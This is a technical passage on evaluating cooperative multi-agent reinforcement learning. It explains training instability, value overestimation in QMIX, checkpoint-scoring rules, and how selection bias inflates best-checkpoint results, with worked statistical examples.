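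None of the three measures subtracts sampling error, which is large in short tests. A team with a constant true win rate of 70% would show a dispersion of about 15 points if tested on 32 games at a time, and about five points with 320 games. Sampling error affects drawdown even more, because the highest score so far is likely to be a lucky one. Over 100 evaluations of the same team at 32 games each, the best score would typically be about 89%, so late in the run the average drawdown would be nearly 20 points.

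Chan and colleagues tell researchers to hold the number of test episodes constant across experiments, and to compare long-term risk only between runs with the same testing interval. This makes rankings of algorithms fairer, though algorithms with different win rates still have different amounts of sampling error. The absolute numbers still reflect both instability and noise unless each test has many episodes.

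They also found that training curves on Atari behave more like a build-up of successive shocks than like noise around a fixed trend. If cooperative runs behave the same way, neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other more than distant ones do, and the subtraction test will show more instability over 50 checkpoints than over ten. A reported remainder should therefore include the length of training it covers.

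### Why small updates can change a policy sharply

A learning update usually changes a network's parameters only slightly, so it is not obvious why a team would play well at one checkpoint and badly at the next. Two explanations come from experiments with single agents.

If an agent always takes the action with the highest estimated value, a small change in its estimates can change which action it takes. Suppose such an agent values attacking at 4.02 and retreating at 4.00 in some situation. If an update lowers the value of attacking by 0.03 and leaves retreating unchanged, the agent will now retreat every time it meets this situation. This can happen even if the situation was not among the few dozen recorded steps used for the update, because the same parameters produce the estimates for every situation.

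Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how often a single update changes an agent's preferred action. They trained two value-based agents on 15 Atari games, with three seeds each, and compared each network with a copy that was one update older. The preferred action differed in about 9% of situations for one agent and 6% for the other. They also asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the preferred action in 10% of situations, and the median guess was 1,000.

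Their follow-up experiments narrowed down the cause. The flips continued at a similar rate with fixed training data, and with training on observed returns instead of the network's own estimates. Replacing the deep network with a linear one greatly reduced the flips. Advantage Learning, which widens the gap between the best action's value and the others, also greatly reduced them. This supports the idea that near-ties cause some of the flips.

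An agent's preferred actions can keep changing without the algorithm being unstable. In Pong, about 5% of preferred actions still changed with every update late in training, when the agent's score had stopped moving. A change is harmless if the two actions are about equally good, and does damage only if their estimated values are close but their consequences differ. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how the damage can build up when unintended changes in the values alter the policy, and unintended changes in the policy then bias the values learned next.

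The other explanation applies to agents that adjust their policies directly. In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) studied how the return changes as the policy's parameters change. They took 600 policies for simulated walking robots from runs of three algorithms (TD3, SAC and PPO). They made 1,000 copies of each policy, applied one update to each copy using a different batch of data, and ran one episode with each updated copy. The simulator and the policies were deterministic and every episode began from the same state, so any difference in return between copies of the same policy came from the updates, not from sampling error.

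For many of the policies, some updates cut the return to less than half its usual level, and for the worst policies roughly 10% of updates did this. The failures were sudden, with a robot walking exactly as before until it made one misstep and fell. Two policies with the same average return could also differ greatly in how often an update made them fail, so a good average return does not show that the next update is safe.

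Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, repeated the measurement for PPO on four simulated robots with ten seeds each. The standard deviation of the return after one update was 106 on the four-legged Ant and 799 on the two-legged Walker2D. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) compared training methods by how large a random change to a policy's parameters could be before the policy failed its task. Policies trained by evolution strategies, which learn by testing randomly altered copies, tolerated changes 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as PPO's policies did, depending on the definition of failure.

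These effects probably carry over to teams, but their size is uncertain. If each update independently changed the preferred action of each of five agents in 10% of situations, it would change the team's joint action in 41% of situations. But agents often share one network, so their changes are far from independent, and a small StarCraft network may change its preferred actions less often than a large Atari one.

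### Causes that come from learning as a team

The best-documented cause of instability in cooperative learning is overestimated joint values. A value-based method learns from targets that include the highest of several noisy value estimates, which tends to be too high. Pan, Rashid and colleagues (2021), in *Regularized Softmax Deep Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, illustrate how this worsens with team size. Suppose every joint action is worth 0.5 but its estimate is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. With $n$ agents and $K$ actions each, the highest estimate averages $K^n/(K^n+1)$. For one agent with five actions that is 0.83, and for three agents it is 0.99.

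The mixing network in QMIX can amplify the error. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Ensembled Multiagent Q-Learning with Hypernet Regularizer*, derived how much. Let $g_i$ be the rate at which the team value rises when agent $i$'s value rises, $\alpha$ the learning rate and $\Delta y$ the overestimate in the target. One update then raises agent $i$'s value by $2\alpha\,\Delta y\,g_i$. The mixing network multiplies each of these increases by $g_i$ again, so the team value rises by about

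$$2\alpha\,\Delta y \sum_i g_i^2$$

With five agents and a learning rate of 0.0005, one update passes on 0.5% of the target's error if every $g_i$ is 1, but 50% if every $g_i$ is 10. The formula assumes that the values were correct before the update, so it describes how the error starts but not how much it grows. Pan and colleagues measured what happens later in a task where three slow predators chase a faster prey. The rates $g_i$ kept rising during training, QMIX's value estimates grew without limit, and the team's return collapsed. Two standard single-agent corrections for overestimation did not prevent this.

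Researchers can check their own runs for value overestimation by comparing the estimated value of the states a team visits with the discounted return it then collects. *QVMix and QVMix-Max* (2020) makes this comparison on StarCraft maps. QMIX overestimated the returns, but two related methods did not.

Agents that learn at the same time can also disrupt each other's learning, but the evidence for this is weaker. For each agent, the environment changes whenever its teammates learn. Vinitsky, Lichtle and colleagues (2020) explain in *Optimizing Mixed Autonomy Traffic Flow With Decentralized Autonomous Vehicles and Multi-Agent RL* that stored experience becomes outdated, because the reward an action earned depended on what the other agents were doing at the time. They did not measure the effect, and their independently learning vehicles performed well despite it.

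Simultaneous updates can also conflict when the data are fresh. If two robots keep colliding in a doorway, both may learn from the same episodes to give way, and then neither goes through. HAPPO, a variant of PPO for teams, updates the agents one at a time instead. *Light Aircraft Game* (Cao, 2025) explains that each agent's update takes into account how the agents before it have just changed.

PPO-style methods limit how far each agent's policy moves in an update, but the joint policy can move much further because the agents' probabilities multiply. If an update raises each agent's probability of its action by 20%, a common limit, the probability of the joint action rises 2.5-fold for five agents and 137-fold for 27. These figures are calculated rather than measured, and agents rarely all move to their limits in the same direction.

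Shared conventions may also be fragile. If two agents earn a reward only when they pick the same side, the team loses the whole reward when one agent switches, and the partner may then switch just as the first agent switches back. The closest evidence is a task in Pan and colleagues' study where one agent sends another a secret message over a public channel. QMIX and a weighted variant of it oscillated on this task, while VDN and QPLEX were among the best performers. A convention that kept breaking would produce this pattern, but so would overestimation, and the experiment did not separate the two causes.

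### Which algorithms have been unstable, and on what evidence

The evidence of instability is strongest for QMIX. Yang and colleagues tuned each baseline with a grid search, then tested QMIX on three particle tasks with five seeds and on four StarCraft maps with six seeds. It failed on all three particle tasks and could not learn stably on any of the four maps. Several modified versions of QMIX were stable on some tasks and failed on others. The StarCraft maps came from a deliberately noisy version of the benchmark, chosen because overestimation is severe there, so these results don't reliably show how QMIX performs on the standard maps.

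*Cooperative EV Charging Assignment Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares QMIX with independent Q-learning in assigning electric cars to charging stations, with five seeds. QMIX came close to its final performance within 25 training episodes, while independent Q-learning was slower and more volatile. The paper attributes independent Q-learning's slowness and volatility to six agents learning at once. QMIX's agents also learn at once, so the difference must come from how the two methods handle simultaneous learning.

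In *Cooperative Energy Scheduling of Multi-Microgrids Based on Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025), QMIX was volatile after about 500 episodes, while MAPPO was stable. A version of MAPPO that valued risk differently was also volatile. *CAMAR* (2025), a benchmark in which agents find routes around obstacles, also found MAPPO stable, with a success rate above 60% after about three million steps, while multi-agent versions of DDPG and SAC learned slowly and unstably. In *AssemblyGrid v1* (2026), a robot production benchmark, QMIX improved only briefly during training.

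Many of these verdicts describe how a learning curve looks, and a curve can look volatile because its tests were short. Cao's study shows how weak such evidence can be. In a simulated air combat game without weapons, HAPPO's evaluation return fell from −13.81 to −66.92 between 510,000 and 1.5 million steps of self-play, in which a team trains against a copy of itself. HASAC, a variant of SAC for teams, rose from −24.88 to 7.82, but over a different range, 130,000 to 610,000 steps. Cao does not report the number of seeds. The opponent also improves in self-play, so a falling return may partly reflect a stronger opponent. For another training mode, Cao describes HAPPO's returns as negative throughout, but the table gives +31.61 at the last measurement.

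One run is not enough to call an algorithm unstable, since a single unlucky seed can produce a collapse that no other seed repeats. The microgrid comparison used a fixed random seed, so it provides little evidence about QMIX in general. One task is not enough either. PPO carried less risk than SAC in *A2Perf*, but in Chan and colleagues' experiments SAC was among the best performers and beat TD3 on every reliability measure during training.

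Untuned settings are probably the most common source of unfairness. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports 82,620 experiments with three algorithms on 18 tasks. In nine of the tasks, settings such as the learning rate affected results more than the choice of algorithm did. Choosing better settings raised cooperative performance by 52.6% on average. These figures measure team performance, not how much it changed between checkpoints, but an algorithm that performs badly because of its settings may well be unstable for the same reason.

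*MARL-BattleGrounds* (2026), a team combat benchmark, followed 54 tuning runs with 30 more that changed one setting at a time. Multiplying the reward by ten produced the largest gain for both Q-learning methods tested. QMIX also gained from training twice as much per game step and from more frequent updates to its target network, the slower-changing copy that supplies its learning targets. Without this tuning, a comparison would have attributed a weakness in the settings to QMIX itself. Tuning for the best final return, as Chan and colleagues did, does not guarantee stable settings, so a claim about instability should state what the tuning optimized.

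### What stabilises training

The simplest remedy for instability is to lower the learning rate towards the end of training. Smaller updates change fewer choices between actions with nearly equal estimated values, and they stay closer to parameters that already work. But a run whose learning rate has fallen almost to zero looks stable partly because it has stopped learning, possibly at a poor policy.

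Parameter averaging keeps the learning rate up and maintains a second set of parameters, which moves a small fraction $\beta$ of the way towards the current ones after each update:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,\bar\theta + \beta\,\theta$$

*Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning* (2024) finds that keeping a moving average of a network's weights can replace the last phase of learning-rate decay. That result is for supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples. *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023) tests averaging on agents that learn to imitate recorded behaviour. Averaging greatly reduced the swings in reward on a walking task without any change to the learning rate, and it helped on some but not all of the other tasks.

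Rahn and colleagues' results suggest why averaging checkpoints works within a run. When they interpolated linearly between the parameters of two policies from the same run, the return almost never dropped sharply along the way, even if hundreds of thousands of updates separated the policies. Between policies from different runs it often did, so averaging the final policies of several seeds is likely to fail.

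Parameter averaging has had mixed results in reinforcement learning. *Echo* (2026) averages the parameters of a helper policy that supplies actions for the critic's learning targets. This raised the final return by 210 on Hopper and 369 on Ant, but lowered it by 687 on Walker, where it also made the results more variable. According to *EMAgnet* (2026), researchers have improved stability in multi-agent learning by pulling the policy towards an averaged copy of itself during training. This changes what the agents learn, whereas averaging only for the test does not.

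Another approach is to reject bad updates. Rahn and colleagues estimated the range of returns that would follow each proposed update and rejected it if the worst outcomes became noticeably worse. Within 40 updates, this reduced the risk of sudden failure more than ordinary training did. However, each update requires many test episodes, which would take a lot of computation in StarCraft.

Jabs and colleagues tried a method that takes less computation. Their critic predicts the whole distribution of returns instead of only the average, and a penalty steers the policy away from states where extreme returns are likely. The table gives the standard deviation of the return after one update, averaged over ten seeds.

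| Task | PPO | Rejecting bad updates | Distribution-predicting critic | Same critic with penalty on extremes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 89 | 94 | 77 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 370 | 313 | 413 |
| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 234 | 58 |
| Walker2D | 799 | 643 | 1,246 | 196 |

The penalty cut the spread by about 75% on Hopper and Walker2D while returns stayed similar, but increased it by more than half on HalfCheetah. Jabs and colleagues point out that HalfCheetah was the only task where the ordinary critic's estimates tracked the actual returns fairly well, so there was less to correct. All four tasks have a single agent.

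The remedies with direct evidence in teams address overestimation. Pan and colleagues penalised QMIX when its joint values differed from the discounted returns the team collected, and replaced the highest value in the learning target with a weighted average that favours high values. Over five seeds, the modified QMIX no longer collapsed on the particle tasks, and it won more often than ordinary QMIX on the StarCraft maps they tried. Training took 5.2 hours instead of 4.8. The strength of the penalty needed tuning because a weak penalty did not prevent the collapse and a strong one slowed learning.

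Yang and colleagues trained several copies of the value networks, computed each target from the lowest estimate among a few copies chosen at random, and added a penalty that keeps the mixing network's weights small. Their method was the only one in their comparison that learned stably on all seven tasks. On one map with five units against six, neither the multiple copies nor the penalty was enough alone.

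Stabilising the policy during training can hurt performance. Schaul and colleagues found that constant changes in the policy help an agent explore. When they made the agent act with an older, more slowly changing copy of its network, its performance sometimes fell, and in most games it collapsed if they also removed random actions. It is safer to collect experience with the changing policy and use averaged parameters only for testing. This requires saving the averaged parameters as well as the current ones.

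## Choosing which checkpoint to score

A typical run produces test results for about 200 joint policies, but a results table usually reports one number per algorithm and task, so the researcher needs a rule for reducing the results to that number. The choice of rule can change which algorithm ranks first, and some rules overstate the team's true value even when each test is unbiased.

### Five scoring rules

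| Rule | How the researcher gets the score | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Last checkpoint | Test the policy that exists when training stops | How good is the team if training stops exactly here? |
| Final metric | Average the last few evaluations | How good is the team at a typical moment near the end? |
| Average over training | Average all the evaluations of the run | How quickly and how well did the team learn? |
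| Maximum return | Average the runs at each evaluation point and take the highest average | How high did the average learning curve get? |
| Absolute metric | Pick the best-scoring checkpoint of each run and test it again on many episodes | How good a team can one save from a run? |

*Two-Bridge* (2026), a StarCraft benchmark in which a team can win by combat or by navigation, scores the last checkpoint of every seed on 32 episodes. Because the checkpoint isn't chosen for its high score, luck is as likely to lower the result as to raise it. But the result depends heavily on when training stops. In the invented run, for example, the late scores had a standard deviation of 15 points. On *Two-Bridge*'s basic maps, no algorithm reached a stable win rate, and win rates mostly stayed below 60%.

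Averaging the last ten evaluations would cut those 15 points to about five if the checkpoints were independent. Neighbouring checkpoints usually resemble each other, so the reduction is smaller.

Yu and colleagues use two versions of this rule. In Google Research Football, where a team tries to score against scripted opponents, they average the success rate over the last ten evaluations of 100 games each, or 1,000 games per run. In StarCraft, they take the median of the last ten win rates, then the median over six seeds. Occasional collapses don't affect the median. A team that wins 95% of its games in six of its last ten evaluations and none in the other four has a median of 95% and a mean of 57%.

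The median also hides small failure rates. A team with a true win rate of 98% wins all 32 battles in about half of its tests, so its median over ten tests is often exactly 100%. Yu and colleagues report 100.0% for many of the easier maps, and some of those teams may well lose occasionally.

A score from the end of training depends on how long training lasted. Yu and colleagues report that one version of MAPPO reached a median win rate of 90.6% on the difficult map MMM2 after training to convergence or ten million steps, but 51.6% when they stopped at the smaller number of steps used for a competing method.

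Averaging over the whole run favors fast learning, so it can change which settings look best. *JointPPO* (2024), a PPO-based method for teams, tested 12 combinations of two settings, with five seeds per combination. The settings were the number of times the algorithm reuses each batch of experience and the limit on how far an update can move the policy. The highest final win rate, 96.9%, came from 15 reuses and the tightest limit, 0.05, while the highest average over training, 68.1%, came from ten reuses and the loosest limit, 0.2. Yu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in MAPPO, where a limit of 0.05 slowed learning on several maps but gave consistently high final results.

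Papoudakis and colleagues report this average alongside a "maximum return". To get the maximum, they average the five runs at each of the 41 evaluation points and take the highest average. Because all five runs have to use the same point, a brief peak in one run raises the maximum only slightly. If each run wins 90% of its games at one evaluation point and 60% at the others, and the peaks fall at different points, the average never exceeds 66%.

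The absolute metric would give the same algorithm 90%, because it uses the best checkpoint from each run. *GEP-PG* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018), a single-agent paper, introduced the metric and defines it as the average performance over 100 test episodes of the best policy found during training.

Some researchers report the whole learning curve instead of choosing a rule for selecting a checkpoint. *StarCraft+* (2025) follows Samvelyan and colleagues in reporting win rates throughout training. A reader who wants a single number from the curve still has to choose a checkpoint, and the peak stands out most.

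### Whether instability should lower the score

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017), a study of how researchers test agents on Atari games, argues that unstable algorithms should score poorly. In its main example, the game Centipede, a method that combined the Sarsa learning rule with hand-designed features reached a high score early and then lost the policy that had earned it. Scoring only the best policy would hide that loss and favor this method over DQN, a deep Q-learning method that was more stable but had a much lower best score.

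Averaging scores over all of training doesn't solve this. Machado and colleagues note that on Centipede this average makes Sarsa look much better than DQN, because the high scores before the collapse outweigh the low ones after it. They propose averaging the last *k* training episodes, with no separate test phase, and use the last 100 in their own benchmark. They report this score at 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames to also show how fast an agent learned. To score well, an agent has to perform well while it is still learning, which suits their goal of agents that improve continually.

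That version works poorly for teams because it scores agents that are still exploring, and in a large team at least one agent acts at random on most steps. A team's final metric should come from test episodes with exploration turned off.

Colas and colleagues, by contrast, criticise the final metric, which averages 100 episodes, ten with each of the last ten policies. They object that the last policies may not be the best, that an average over different policies "does not mean much", and that a researcher may want to save and reuse a good earlier policy.

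They compared the two metrics on two control tasks, running DDPG, GEP and GEP-PG with 20 seeds each. In Continuous Mountain Car, an underpowered car earns 100 points for reaching a hilltop and loses points for using its engine. An agent that hasn't yet found the hilltop therefore learns to stop accelerating, and many runs never succeed. In Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged body earns reward for running fast. DDPG learns a single best action for each situation, GEP is an exploration method, and GEP-PG first collects varied experience with GEP and then trains DDPG on it.

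| Algorithm on Half-Cheetah | Final metric | Absolute metric | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, noise on actions | 3,596 | 3,943 | 10% |
| DDPG, noise on network parameters | 4,961 | 5,445 | 10% |
| GEP-PG, noise on actions | 4,521 | 5,033 | 11% |
| GEP-PG, noise on network parameters | 5,740 | 6,118 | 7% |
| GEP alone | 2,105 | 2,140 | 2% |

On Half-Cheetah, the absolute and final metrics give the same ranking. They were highly correlated across DDPG runs, with a fitted slope close to 1, because performance kept rising and the best policies came near the end. On Mountain Car, the correlation was statistically significant, but the slope was far from 1. The absolute metric was almost always good there, while the final metric varied widely from run to run. Colas and colleagues concluded that the absolute metric is better to report and suggested showing individual runs when learning is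 unstable.

The right metric depends on whether the agents keep learning once they are in use. If they do, the team can't return to an earlier policy without some loss, so a collapse in performance matters and the final metric is the relevant one. In most cooperative benchmarks, though, the agents train in a simulator and then stop learning. A researcher who can test 200 checkpoints and keep the best has no reason to use a worse one, so the absolute metric describes the team that would be put into use. The standard protocol for cooperative learning, from Gorsane and colleagues, uses the absolute metric for that kind of setting.

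However, the absolute metric doesn't measure stability. Two algorithms can have the same absolute score even if one keeps its best policy for a million steps and the other loses it within 10,000. Reporting the final metric too, as Colas and colleagues did, requires no extra evaluation, because the in-training evaluations already include it.

A team's checkpoint has to include every agent from the same point in training. Combining the best version of one agent with a later version of its partner creates an untested joint policy, and the two agents may follow different conventions.

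### Why the best score is too high

Suppose a team's true win rate stays at 70% throughout. Each of its $K$ scores is then the true value $V$ plus a sampling error $e_k$, and the highest score contains the largest of the $K$ errors. A single error averages zero, but the largest of many is nearly always positive:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_k X_k\right] = V + \mathbb{E}\left[\max_k e_k\right] > V$$

This excess is the selection bias, and its size follows from the distribution of the best score. If the $K$ tests are independent and each score is at most $x$ with probability $F(x)$, the best score is at most $x$ with probability $F(x)^K$. With 32 games per test, a team with a true win rate of 70% wins 29 or more games in only 0.55% of tests. Over 200 tests, the chance that this happens at least once is $1 - 0.9945^{200}$, or 67%. The best of the 200 tests averages 28.9 wins, or 90%.

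The invented run peaked at 29 wins in 32 games and had a final score of 70%. A team with a constant 70% win rate would be expected to reach about that peak. A real team starts out untrained, so its early evaluations can't be the best. This makes little difference, because the best of 100 tests at a constant 70% still averages 89%.

For returns, and roughly for win rates, the expected best score is

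$$V + m_K \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of episodes per test, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single return, and $m_K$ is the average of the largest of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.25 for 50, 2.75 for 200 and 3.24 for 1,000. For the 70% team this formula gives 92% instead of the exact 90%, because it ignores the ceiling at 100%. The next table allows for the ceiling.

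| Episodes per test | Expected best of 10 tests | Best of 50 tests | Best of 200 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 82% | 87% | 90% |
| 100 | 77% | 80% | 82% |
| 320 | 74% | 76% | 77% |
| 1,000 | 72% | 73% | 74% |

The bias grows slowly with the number of tests and shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes per test. Testing half as often barely reduces it, but running four times as many episodes per test halves it. The best of 200 tests would be about 71% with the 10,000 episodes per checkpoint that Leroy and colleagues ran.

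Papoudakis and colleagues' rule is much less biased than a peak from a single run, because each of its 41 scores pools 500 episodes from five runs. For teams that stay at 70% in every run, the expected maximum is about 74%, compared with about 80% if the best of 41 evaluations is picked separately in each run. The 95% confidence interval they report with the maximum measures how much the five runs differ at the chosen point, but it doesn't correct for choosing that point by its score.

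Selection bias can also distort comparisons because it differs between algorithms. With 200 tests of 32 games, a team with a constant true win rate of 50% has an expected best score of 74%. A team with a true win rate of 90% will almost certainly score 100% on at least one test. Comparing best scores shrinks the true difference of 40 points to 26.

### When the checkpoints really differ

In most runs the true value does change, and then the best-scoring checkpoint is partly lucky and partly good. Suppose the true values of the checkpoints vary around an average $\mu$ with standard deviation $\tau$, and each score adds a sampling error with standard error $s = \sigma/\sqrt{n}$. If both are roughly normal, the expected true value of a checkpoint with score $X$ is

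$$\mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}\,(X - \mu)$$

The fraction is the share of the variance on the curve that comes from real change. It is also the share of a high score's lead over the average that will survive a new test. The best of $K$ scores has an expected lead of $m_K\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}$, so the expected fall on re-testing is

$$m_K \frac{s^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2 + s^2}}$$

The next table shows this for a warehouse team like the one used earlier, with an average return of 12.4 and a standard deviation of 6.0 per episode. The researcher picks the best of 100 checkpoints and retests it on new episodes.

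| Standard deviation of the true value between checkpoints | Fall after tests of 32 episodes | 100 episodes | 320 episodes | 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no instability) | 2.7 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | under 0.1 |

Longer tests reduce the fall in the best checkpoint's score on re-testing. More instability in learning also reduces it, because when the checkpoints differ a lot, the one with the best score is more likely to be really better than the others. A small fall is therefore not evidence that learning was stable.

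Short tests also lead researchers to choose worse checkpoints. If the true values of 100 checkpoints have a standard deviation of 1, the best checkpoint has an expected true value of 14.91. The checkpoint with the highest score in 32-episode tests has an average true value of only 14.12, although its test score averages 16.06. With 320-episode tests, the chosen checkpoint's true value averages 14.78. These figures assume the checkpoints are independent, so they are only a guide for real runs.

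For the invented run, the formula estimates that the 29-win checkpoint has a true win rate of 70% if the team never changed. If the team's true win rate varied with a standard deviation of 13 points, real change accounts for 72% of the variance on the curve, and the estimate rises to about 85%. The researcher can't tell from the peak score alone which case applies.

The absolute metric rises with the number of evaluations when learning is unstable. With 100 episodes per test and a standard deviation of 1, the chosen warehouse checkpoint averages 14.3 when picked from 41 checkpoints and 14.8 when picked from 200. The increase reflects a better team, not a bias, but it means that a comparison is fair only if every algorithm gets the same number of evaluations, of the same length.

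### Selecting on some episodes and scoring on others

Choosing the checkpoint on one set of episodes and scoring it on another avoids selection bias. The errors in the new test don't depend on the choice, so the new average is as likely to be too low as too high. Machado and colleagues ask for this second, independent evaluation whenever researchers report a best score, and the absolute metric includes one. Colas and colleagues chose a checkpoint using in-training tests of ten episodes each, then scored it on 100 episodes, so at least 90 of those had to be new.

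Saving the best checkpoint takes little storage because the software keeps one copy of all the agents' networks and overwrites it whenever an evaluation beats the previous record. The maximum-return rule needs more storage because it uses every run's checkpoint from the best point in training, which is known only after all the runs have finished.

When in-training tests are short, a second round of selection finds a better checkpoint. The researcher tests each of the ten highest-scoring checkpoints on 320 new episodes and picks the one with the highest average reward. At 50 steps per episode, this takes 160,000 steps, or 8% of a two-million-step run. The chosen checkpoint then needs a third test on new episodes, because the highest of ten scores tends to be too high.

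A re-test gives a biased result if the researcher uses it to choose a checkpoint again. Suppose a researcher re-tests both the peak checkpoint and the last one on 320 games each and reports the higher win rate. If both have a true win rate of 70%, the reported figure averages 71.4%. This bias is small, but it grows with every extra candidate.

The episodes used for the final score must differ from those used to choose the checkpoint in ways that affect the policy's performance. On a StarCraft map with random events, new random seeds are enough. If the environment has a limited list of scenarios, such as street layouts or weather records, new seeds on the old scenarios remove only part of the bias. Some scenarios happen to suit one checkpoint more than the others, and that checkpoint will keep its advantage in any test that reuses them. Such environments therefore need separate sets of scenarios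 for training, choosing the checkpoint (validation) and final scoring (test).

*CoRe-MARL* (Chowdhury, Prapti and colleagues, 2026) simulates six relief centres, each an agent, that share perishable supplies after a disaster. Its 200 fixed disruption scenarios are divided into 160 for training, 20 for validation and 20 for testing, with five types of disruption equally represented in each part. Training lasts 30,000 episodes, so the agents meet each training scenario nearly 190 times, and a high score on those scenarios could reflect memorisation.

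Chowdhury and colleagues ran the validation scenarios every 160 episodes and the test scenarios once, with the final policies. They describe no search for the best checkpoint, and the validation and test results agree fairly well, as expected without one. At the end of training, MAPPO met 11.4% more of the demand than IPPO on the validation scenarios and 12.0% more on the test scenarios. Its advantage at the worst-served centre was 31.0% on validation and 28.7% on test.

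The weakness of the design is that it uses only 20 test scenarios. For the simplest baseline, in which centres never share supplies, the fraction of demand met had a standard deviation of 0.075 across these scenarios, which gives a standard error of 0.017. Comparing the methods on the same scenarios removed some of this noise from the differences between them.

Wang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for V2X Resource Allocation*, searched for the best checkpoint and then measured the effect of that search. Their agents are radio links between vehicles, which choose channels and transmission power while trying not to interfere with each other. They ran each of eight algorithms five times, with 100 evaluations per run. In the tasks with varying traffic, each evaluation consisted of one episode on each of nine fixed arrangements of vehicles. Like Papoudakis and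 colleagues, they picked the evaluation point with the highest average over the five runs and reported that average.

They recognised that using the same nine arrangements 100 times could inflate the result, so they retested the chosen policies on 100 arrangements they had not used for training or selection. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is a strong reference method, the new scores were generally lower, differing from the old ones by 0.02 on average and by at most 0.06. Selection bias may not be the only cause, because the nine hand-picked arrangements could be a little easier than the 100 random ones.

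Wang and colleagues conclude that the main comparisons still hold, which is convincing where the differences are large. With 16 agents and full information, the best method that learns a policy directly beat the best value-based method by 0.47. The conclusion is less convincing for small differences, such as MAPPO's lead of 0.01 to 0.03 over IPPO when each agent saw only local information, because scores shifted by about that much on re-testing. For differences that small, the scores on the 100 new arrangements should be the main result and the maximum secondary.

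Papadopoulos and colleagues' rule is harder to interpret. Their main score is the average return over five seeds of the "best policy in convergence", which they define as the policy with the best return "of the last 50 test episodes". Each of their evaluations has 100 episodes, so this could mean half of one evaluation, or they may have meant the last 50 evaluations.

The second reading would matter a good deal, because the best of 50 evaluations of 100 games averages 80% for a team whose true win rate stays at 70%, and their description of the set-up doesn't include a re-test. The last 50 evaluations would also cover half of training in their shortest experiments (five million steps) but only 2.5% in the longest (100 million). Large differences, such as that between an algorithm that collects food and one that collects none, hold under either reading, but close rankings might not.

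A re-test meant to measure selection bias should change only the episodes. *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a contest that changed more. In the first stage, each submitted policy controlled all 128 agents in a game world, and the organisers used the scores to choose finalists. In the second stage, nine policies shared a world, each controlling 14 agents, on 256 new maps and over 1,800 episodes in total. Using new maps was good practice. But the top score rose from 17.09 to 25.21, whereas selection bias alone would have made it fall. The organisers explain that strong opponents can hold each other's agents back, so a policy that faces 127 copies of itself may score lower than it would against weaker rivals. The second stage was a fair way to rank the finalists, but comparing the two stages does not measure how much luck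 raised their first-stage scores.

### Tuning adds a second selection

Researchers also use evaluation scores to choose hyperparameters, the settings such as the learning rate that they fix before training. Papoudakis and colleagues tuned each algorithm on one task per environment. They trained every combination of settings with three seeds, found each combination's maximum return over the evaluation points, and kept the combination with the highest maximum.

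Selecting the best evaluation point and then the best combination inflates the reported win rate twice. For example, a researcher might try 12 combinations, as many as in the *JointPPO* grid, that all produce teams with a constant win rate of 70%. With three runs of 100 episodes at each of 41 evaluation points, the best point of any one combination averages about 76%. The best of all 12 averages about 78%, so the researcher would see a clear winner even though all the combinations perform equally well.

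Tuning inflates the published result if the tuning runs also supply the published scores, because the chosen settings may have scored well partly by luck. Scoring new runs trained with new seeds removes this bias, although the chosen settings may still not be the best ones. It is safest to tune on validation scenarios and seeds and not look at the test set until the settings are fixed.

Testing on tasks not used for tuning gives further protection. Machado and colleagues recommend choosing settings on some games and evaluating on others, so that the settings aren't fitted to the games that produce the results. Papoudakis and colleagues similarly tuned on one task in each environment and used those settings for its other tasks. Of their 19 tasks in the four main environments, 15 were not used for tuning.

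The size of the search also matters, because an algorithm tried with more combinations of settings has more chances at a lucky score. In the experiments where Yu and colleagues tuned the competing methods themselves, they gave those methods a grid as large as the one for MAPPO and IPPO. Equal grids still leave a bias, which is larger for noisier algorithms because they gain more from the same number of tries.

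The scoring rule used in tuning also matters, as the *JointPPO* grid shows. Tuning for maximum return favours settings that produce high peaks, even if the team then loses what it has learned.

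## Finding out why the final evaluation disagrees with the training curve

In the invented run, the peak of 29 wins in 32 games (90.6%) is 20.6 points above the final score of 70%. Four checks can show how much of such a gap comes from luck, from test conditions and from real change in the team. Their order matters because each check is easier to interpret once the earlier ones have ruled out other explanations.

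1. Confirm that both numbers come from the same checkpoint. If they do, the team did not change between the two tests, which rules out instability. If they don't, the researcher needs both checkpoints.
2. Re-test the checkpoint behind the in-training score on many new episodes, with every in-training setting unchanged. If the score falls towards the final one, the original score was lucky. If it holds, the gap comes from the settings or from a real change in the team.
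3. Keep that checkpoint and change the settings one at a time to those of the final evaluation, then change all of them together. A setting that moves the score by more than the margin of error is part of the cause. If the joint change is much larger than the separate changes added up, the settings interact.
4. Re-test neighbouring checkpoints under one fixed set of settings. Similar scores mean that performance was steady at that stage of training, and widely different scores mean that it was unstable.

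### The checks applied to the invented run

According to the training log, the 29 wins came from the checkpoint at 1,330,000 steps and the 224 wins from the one at 2,000,000, so the two results come from different teams. Suppose the software saved a checkpoint at every evaluation and both files still exist.

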